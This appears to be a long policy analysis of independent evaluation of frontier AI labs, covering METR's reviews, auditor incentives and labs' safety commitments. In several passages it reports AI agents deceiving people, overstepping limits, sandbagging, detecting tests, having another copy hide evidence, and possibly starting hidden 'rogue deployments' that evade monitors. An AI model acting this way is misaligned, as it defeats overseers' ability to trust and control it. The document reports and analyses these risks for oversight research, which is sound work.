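METR's tasks have clear instructions and scores that a computer can calculate, and none requires knowledge of a company's old code or a conversation with a colleague. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Time horizons also vary by subject, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A good score on these tasks therefore probably overstates how much of a professional's job the model could do.

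A short test can also be wrong in the other direction, because people who work with a model for a year might find better ways to use it than testers find in ten days. I don't know of a good way to estimate the net effect of these two errors, and labs that report a single number usually don't try to.

Another problem is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. METR saw substantial test awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. Apollo Research raised a similar worry about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception may have reflected either good behaviour or awareness that it was being tested. A model could also do badly on purpose to seem less capable. METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning and judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, but this check works only if the reasoning is visible and honest.

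METR found Sol's visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches this much would probably also catch something worse. METR might be more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

I find this reasoning persuasive, but it makes a clean result hard for a reviewer to interpret. While a bad result shows that the model misbehaves, a clean one might show only that it has become better at hiding its misbehavior. To tell the difference, the reviewer needs to know how the lab trained the model and what the lab's internal monitoring has detected. METR considers this impossible to establish in a traditional test before release.

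### Inside four companies

A review that begins two weeks before release also comes late, because the lab may already have used the model for months. During that time, the model can write the company's software and help build its successor. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could act against instructions on the company's own systems. METR argued in a January 2025 post, listed in its *Updates*, that models can be dangerous before public deployment.

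METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, was an attempt to deal with this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

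METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use of agents. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

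To assess agents' motives, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour and relied more on real incidents, including some that the companies had reported privately. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

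As for opportunity, the most advanced models still needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, and monitors could read that reasoning. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the exercise was broad enough for METR to put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

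This is a more useful conclusion than a time horizon, because it concerns harm and takes the company's defences into account. But it applies only to the models of February and March. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, so the reassuring half of the finding was already starting to go out of date by publication. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, so a reader can't tell from the report which was the safest.

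### Checking a lab's argument

METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed with the conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate.

The section was about automated research. An AI that could do researchers' work could speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do even an entry-level researcher's job at the company, and that the risk of a catastrophe through automated research was therefore very low. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were by then too easy for the model, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

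METR found in May that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a survey of 16 people each answer is worth about six percentage points. The more fundamental objection was that the argument considered only full automation. AI that made human researchers several times faster could add to the same danger long before it replaced them.

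Based only on the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed in the end because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research since its release. This doesn't help much with the next model, because a lab deciding whether to release it won't have months of public use as evidence, so the argument has to be good enough by itself.

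Anthropic planned changes to the section, and METR wrote a second review that took them into account. METR expected the public report to reflect those changes in substance, though not necessarily in wording. It still advised readers to use the first review, which judged the report as Anthropic had originally submitted it. METR had also recommended a bigger survey with finer answer options, and other sources of evidence that would give earlier warning.

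By September, Anthropic was addressing acceleration short of full automation, whether or not the review had prompted this. Anthropic stated in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. That may well be true, but METR had said that its test was not meant to verify compliance with a threshold.

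METR returned to the subject in November with much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had read both a private version of the report and the public one, and found that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

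### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

METR had better access when it spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and training efficiency, internal surveys, and figures on how much code the staff produced. It also interviewed about 15 key employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the findings at length.

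The analysis began with an index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR then looked for causes and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI assistance doubling the pace. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. It also judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

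Access to unreleased models changed what the evidence supported. With public models alone, Mowshowitz points out, one could still argue that there had been a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had not released the models behind the acceleration, so the September test of Opus 5.5 would not have covered them.

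The interviews and polls show why METR was so wary of surveys in May. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were simply 12 times as productive, the company's models should be improving much more than twice as fast. Some of the gap may be real, because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish. Some of it is probably because people are bad at this kind of estimate.

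METR acknowledged that the speedup might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look higher. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information.

Readers can also disagree about what the doubling means for Anthropic's policy. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for a little over half of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to somewhat more than 1.5 times what it was. Anthropic's September statement that it saw no sustained doubling attributable to AI could then still be true. If AI accounts for nearly all of the increase, the statement looks wrong, or at least out of date. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy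 and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Outsiders can't settle this from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands in relation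 to its policy.

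## Can a reviewer chosen by the lab be independent?

METR could investigate Anthropic for 11 weeks because Anthropic invited it in, and Anthropic then decided how much of the evidence the public would see. Under the Accord, each company that signed likewise picks its own auditor, negotiates the terms and can hire a different auditor the following year. An honest reviewer can do good work under these conditions, but it risks not being chosen again if it reports bad news.

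### A model of the incentive

Suppose a reviewer has found that a model is dangerous. It can report this, or it can write a favourable report that it knows to be false. Let V be the value of the future work it hopes to get, and q the probability that an honest bad report would lose it that work. Honesty then costs the reviewer qV on average. Let L be what the reviewer would lose if someone exposed a false report (other clients, its reputation, damages in court), and p the probability of exposure. Lying costs pL on average. A reviewer that cares only about money is therefore honest when

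pL > qV

Suppose the lab's contracts are worth $2 million a year for five years, so V is $10 million, and an unfavorable report has a 40% chance of ending them. Honesty then costs the reviewer $4 million on average. Exposure would cost the reviewer $20 million but has only a 10% chance of happening, so lying costs $2 million on average, and the reviewer lies. Honesty would cost less than lying only if the chance of exposure were above 20%.

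Most proposed reforms change one of the four terms:

| Reform | What changes | Cost of honesty (qV) | Cost of lying (pL) | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $4m | $2m | No |
| A third party chooses the reviewer | q falls from 40% to 5% | $0.5m | $2m | Yes |
| Reviewers rotate off after a short term | V falls from $10m to $3m | $1.2m | $2m | Yes |
| A second team repeats some of the tests | p rises from 10% to 25% | $4m | $5m | Yes |
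| A dishonest reviewer loses its licence | L rises from $20m to $50m | $4m | $5m | Yes |
| The lab and reviewer disclose their contract | p rises from 10% to 12% | $4m | $2.4m | No |
| A common fund pays, but the lab still chooses | Nothing | $4m | $2m | No |

These numbers are invented, but the last row doesn't depend on them. If the lab can choose a different reviewer next year, the current one stands to lose the same income whoever pays. Pooled funding removes this pressure only if the lab also gives up choosing the reviewer.

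Pressure on a reviewer is usually subtle. Without telling an outright lie, a reviewer can agree to a narrower scope, soften a summary or put the worst finding in an appendix. Outsiders would struggle to prove that any of these was dishonest, so the chance of being caught is close to zero. A lab also doesn't have to punish a reviewer, since it can simply not invite them. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

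Even a nonprofit that takes no fees from a lab depends on it for access to the models and staff it studies. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

The fullest attempt so far to give a reviewer both access and freedom began on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised embedded evaluators in an essay a month earlier, before the company signed the Accord.

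Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to the French technology site Clubic. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It worries that the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share architectural details when a question requires them.

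Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. In return, METR's review team has signed binding agreements. It works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

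Other reviewers get less. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

- In the first tier, a reviewer carries out a narrow investigation with whatever access Anthropic grants, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Reviewers in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact, and they can dispute the redactions publicly.
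- The third tier adds employee-like access to similar publication rights. METR is the only member.

Anthropic gives new partners less access and narrower publication rights because it wants to find out whether they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. This is reasonable, but it also gives reviewers an incentive to reach conclusions Anthropic will like. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing Anthropic now, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic could weaken this incentive by publishing its criteria for such decisions in advance and leaving the reviewer's conclusions out of them.

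Payment is a bigger problem for Accenture. In September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the consulting firm's AI business, would be its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent of it, but Clubic reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the first phase. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding embedded evaluation, and thinks the state or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for it.

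### The negotiations over publication

In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But in a Reuters report published two days before Anthropic's announcement, two people familiar with the negotiations said that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. One of them said that Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October in talks with some evaluators.

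Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that reviewers it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them, a rule that now governs the first tier. OpenAI said that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

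Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but in a safety review the confidential information may be the evidence for the reviewer's findings. For example, if a reviewer wants to report that a lab used ten times as much computing power to train a model as to test its safeguards, the lab could object that both figures are trade secrets.

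The labs also feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having lab employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Either measure might stop leaks, but employees are less likely to speak frankly about a failed safeguard when a colleague is watching. If the second rule applied to whole reviewing organisations, it would make them more dependent on a single company, because a reviewer with only one client could lose all its income by offending that client, rather than the sixth it would risk with six equal clients.

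On 14 October, the day before the arrangement became public, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access. In an earlier public letter, evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed it.

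OpenAI has offered some of this in principle. In September it said that labs and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and that assessors should control their findings while labs protect sensitive information. It has also let outsiders test its safeguards. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found new vulnerabilities. METR published the results on 22 October.

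The two nonprofits' investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the most informative case, because they described the pressure they were under. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that their judgement calls in drafting and editing were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

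METR and Redwood were worried about losing access to future incidents, for themselves and for other investigators, and that worry could lead to this result without any greed or dishonesty. Any reviewer who wants these investigations to continue will have the same worry as long as labs can refuse them.

### When the evidence is missing

Redactions affect the model's p, the chance of exposure. If nobody else can see the evidence, nobody else can show that the reviewer got it wrong, whether through dishonesty or by mistake.

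A reviewer can reduce the harm from redactions by reporting whether the missing text matters. For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report in March, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that the public version left out. In its May report on four companies, METR stated that no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. A reader who trusts METR can then mostly rely on the published argument.

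The November report on the pace of research at Anthropic failed this test because Anthropic heavily redacted it, which also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, as NDTV reported. Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that this investigation was separate from the embedded arrangement, so it doesn't show how the October terms will work in practice.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), gave much the same reasons for the redactions as McCandlish had in November.

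The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that labs were putting competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic's argument against publication is fairly strong, because a description of what makes AI research faster would help anyone trying to speed it up. It is a much weaker argument against letting a few people read the report in confidence. A parliamentary committee might leak, but Anthropic could also show the full version to a second group of researchers, who would say publicly only whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

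Companies sometimes disclose more in studies of themselves than independent reviewers do. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's November study of how AI was speeding up its research contained richer data than METR's report on Anthropic. OpenAI chose which data to publish, but readers could check more of the reasoning in its study than in METR's.

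### METR's funding and ties

METR is funded mostly by donations. The supporters it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), The Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

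METR refuses money from AI companies, as well as donations from employees of frontier labs or made at those employees' direction. It does accept free use of models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably pay for this use itself if one lab withdrew it, but it could not buy what it would need to regain access to a lab's internal records. So for METR, V is mostly access, and L is large because donors would have little reason to fund an evaluator that nobody believed.

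METR has a different conflict of interest involving UK AISI, which has given it money and also asked it for an outside view of AISI's own testing incident in July. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclose conflicts it can't remove, but a reader who knows only that METR takes no money from AI companies could miss this one.

Some reviewers also have personal ties to the labs. Mother Jones reported that one co-author of the November study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy so that anyone who receives such an offer must step aside. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but in May METR had acknowledged "strong social ties" between some of its staff and people who work for the labs. METR's Ajeya Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board.

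David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who think that METR is not really independent of Anthropic, because both have roots in the same AI safety movement. The incentive model doesn't cover this objection. A shared outlook might make METR too quick to find danger rather than too lenient, and a company whose chief executive is calling for the industry to slow down may sometimes welcome an alarming report. METR has published plenty of criticism of Anthropic. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that a section of the company's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is good evidence against simple favouritism, but it can't rule out a shared blind spot. A second reviewer from a different background would answer Sacks's objection better than any further disclosure by METR.

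### Six people

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because big banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employees receive. Krell still preferred the arrangement to nothing, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it "the best news I've seen all week".

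METR's November study took four researchers 11 weeks, or about 44 person-weeks if they all worked on it full-time. At that rate, a team of six could finish roughly six such investigations a year. That might be enough for the most important questions about loss of control, but it would leave little time to check whether the biology filters work, whether the weights are secure, or whether each of a dozen model releases followed the company's procedures. Krell's proposed test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

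Bank examiners also have legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic wants it there.

### Pollution audits and bond ratings

Other industries have let companies choose their own reviewers for much longer, and economists have measured the results. The best experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories must have regular environmental audits. Traditionally, each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

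Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator to test an alternative over two years. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

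Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

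The effect held when the researchers compared the same audit firms' work under both sets of rules. This suggests that a field can get more honest reports from the reviewers it already has, which matters for AI because there are few people to choose from. However, the experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the readings all at once, so it can't show how much any one of these changes would have achieved alone.

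Bond ratings are a closer match in one respect, since a few large agencies dominate the business. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

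S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that promised higher fees or came from weaker borrowers. The incentive model explains this pattern, because V was larger for bonds with higher fees and a generous rating was worth more to weaker borrowers. This was not a randomised experiment, and S&P's new ratings could in principle have been more accurate, for instance if paying customers gave it more information. But better information doesn't easily explain why the ratings rose only for those bonds.

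### What carries over to AI

The auditors in Gujarat measured smoke, so a second technician could repeat their measurements at the same chimney with the same instrument. Another team can likewise rerun some AI evaluations, such as hacking tests, and compare the scores. But no instrument measures whether a model would try to escape human control. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove. Repeating the work does little to deter false reports if nobody can prove them wrong.

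The audits were also mandatory, and a regulator could punish the factories. A lab in a voluntary scheme could withdraw if it disliked the reviewer it was assigned by lottery.

Taking the choice of reviewer away from the lab would help even though there are few reviewers. In the model, most of the benefit of random assignment comes from this change, because a reviewer then can't lose its next job by offending the lab it is reviewing. Most of the benefit would therefore remain even with only three organisations, when each lab would get its favourite a third of the time. A third party could also make the choice without a lottery, by assigning a biosecurity group to biological risks and METR to loss of control.

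An established reviewer has some protection because credible reviewers are scarce. If Anthropic dismissed METR after a bad report, everyone in the field would notice, and Anthropic would have no equally credible replacement. This may be part of why METR has better terms than SecureBio or Accenture. A new firm has no such leverage, and the companies that signed the Accord have until 31 December to hire their auditors.

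Rotation lowers V, but it works less well in a small field. A lab's systems take months to understand, and three organisations rotating among six labs would keep losing that knowledge. Rotating the individuals while the organisation stays, as is done with bank examiners, would preserve more of it. Rules that make people wait before moving between labs and reviewers have a similar drawback, because many people who know how frontier models work learned it at a lab.

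### Proposals from the evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations that includes METR, SecureBio and RAND, published a standard called AEF-1 in late 2025. It sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. A common standard gives a small firm some of the bargaining power that METR has on its own, because it can refuse a bad contract by citing conditions its competitors also insist on. This works only if competitors do insist on them, and a consulting firm outside the association could accept weaker conditions.

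The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, works on how auditing should develop but does not audit labs itself. Its *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "assurance levels". At the lowest, auditors examine a system for a limited time; at the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. Such a scale would make it harder for a lab to present a week of testing as a thorough audit, which is useful even if the lab chose and paid the auditor.

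No new institution is needed for a lab and its reviewer to publish their contract, including the fee, the scope, the rules on redaction and the grounds on which either side can end it. Judging by the table, disclosure changes the incentives only slightly, but it would let readers see whether a favourable report came from a reviewer that needed the lab's approval to publish. Accreditation would do more if someone other than the labs could revoke it. It would raise L, because a reviewer could lose the right to work for any lab.

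## Have the labs kept their promises?

The biggest American labs have mostly kept the easiest part of their promises, as they usually let some outsiders test a flagship model before releasing it. They have a worse record on publishing documents on time and giving testers long enough, and four of them have weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. No outside body has the job of checking all this, so the evidence comes mainly from researchers and campaigners who read what the labs publish and score it.

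### The White House commitments

The most detailed scorecard, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), splits the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them for the 15 companies that signed that year and for Apple, which signed in July 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that it had done what the question described. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

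The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Eight of the 16 companies showed that they had used outside testers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not, despite their high totals, while Stability AI did with a total of only 37%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered all the dangers the White House had listed. Five of the six companies that later signed the Accord were in the study, and all five earned the point for outside testing. The sixth, xAI, had not signed the 2023 commitments.

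Some of the other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety practices, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Fourteen got full marks for watermarking, many of them because they made no audio or image models. Every company reported what its model could do, as companies also do in advertising, but only five reported their safety evaluations.

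A single judgement can also change the results a lot. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. Giving Palantir no points in the first figure and full marks in the second would produce exactly this gap.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise of a safety framework is easier to check because it had a deadline, the French summit that opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, announced that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully met the promise. This strict standard groups companies that published an incomplete framework with those that published nothing.

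Ten of the 16 companies appear in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks. In June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai (the Chinese company that signed as Zhipu.ai) still had not produced the frameworks they promised, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The most recent broad scorecard is the July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. FLI gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, under 37 headings. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas and could weigh the headings as they saw fit. FLI averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0. Five of the companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai) also answered a survey.

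The overall scores are a poor guide to outside testing, so the table shows the two separately. The last column covers each company's flagship model at the time.

| Company | Overall score | Grade for risk assessment | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | UK AISI |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | UK AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and individual experts |
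| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and five others |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | None mentioned publicly |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | Not specified |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | None mentioned publicly |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | None mentioned publicly |

Four of the nine companies named outside testers, but the number of testers is a poor guide to quality. Anthropic had the highest overall score and named only one, while Meta had half that score and named eight. UK AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's model when checking it for signs of misalignment, whereas some of Meta's eight were consultants who helped plan and interpret the company's work on biological risks.

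FLI also looked for evidence that an independent expert had checked each company's own safety evaluations and its interpretation of them, which is a more demanding standard than outside testing. It found no mention of such a check for any of the nine flagship models. This probably understates Anthropic's record slightly, because METR had published a review of the company's sabotage report in March, but that report was about an earlier model.

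The overall score also reflects military work, the treatment of whistleblowers and whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, so it isn't a compliance rate. Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28 in the new edition, which lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is large enough to take seriously.

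### Gemini 2.5 Pro

A lab can also publish a document too late to be much use. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. A short card followed about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them.

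Google can argue that it kept to the wording of both commitments. The Seoul text promises transparency but sets no date for reports on individual models, and the 2023 commitments require a report only for "significant" public releases. But the public could use Gemini 2.5 Pro during those three weeks, and calling it experimental did not make it any safer. If that label is enough to postpone a report, a lab can delay one indefinitely by continuing to call the model experimental.

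### Tests that end too soon

With GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI kept a promise about testing but did not learn very much from the tests in time. On paper, the model's outside testing was the most thorough in FLI's table. OpenAI gave testers a version without the usual refusals and showed the model's reasoning to those who needed it.

No tester had continuous access for more than three weeks, which is at most 15 business days, short of the 20 in the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI also told FLI that the outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after its own employees were already using the model widely. If a tester had found that the model tended to break out of its restrictions, the warning would have come after it had been in use inside OpenAI for some time. The Hugging Face break-in makes this a realistic worry.

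None of this broke the 2023 commitments, but it was avoidable. Meta reported that outsiders finished testing its flagship, Muse Spark, before its own staff began using it widely.

Google gave outside testers at most three weeks with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It wrote the public summary of their findings and had the final say over the text. OpenAI also has the final say over what appears in its system cards, though testers can publish freely about any tests they repeat on the released model.

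Short testing periods rule out some of the most informative experiments. In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. FLI found no such trial for any of the nine flagships. Anthropic had run trials with its previous model, and novices had used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models, in a randomised trial in a real laboratory. When it revised its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) said these studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

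### Anthropic's rewritten policy

A lab can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case, because it was the first safety framework and other companies modelled theirs on it.

The original policy of September 2023 tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. In a passage that PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, compare the two versions in detail. The main changes are these:

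| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Anthropic implied that it would pause | No promise to pause; Anthropic explains why it is going ahead |
| Guarding weights against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic could lower its own | Anthropic starts lower, and does more if others do or if it has a clear lead |
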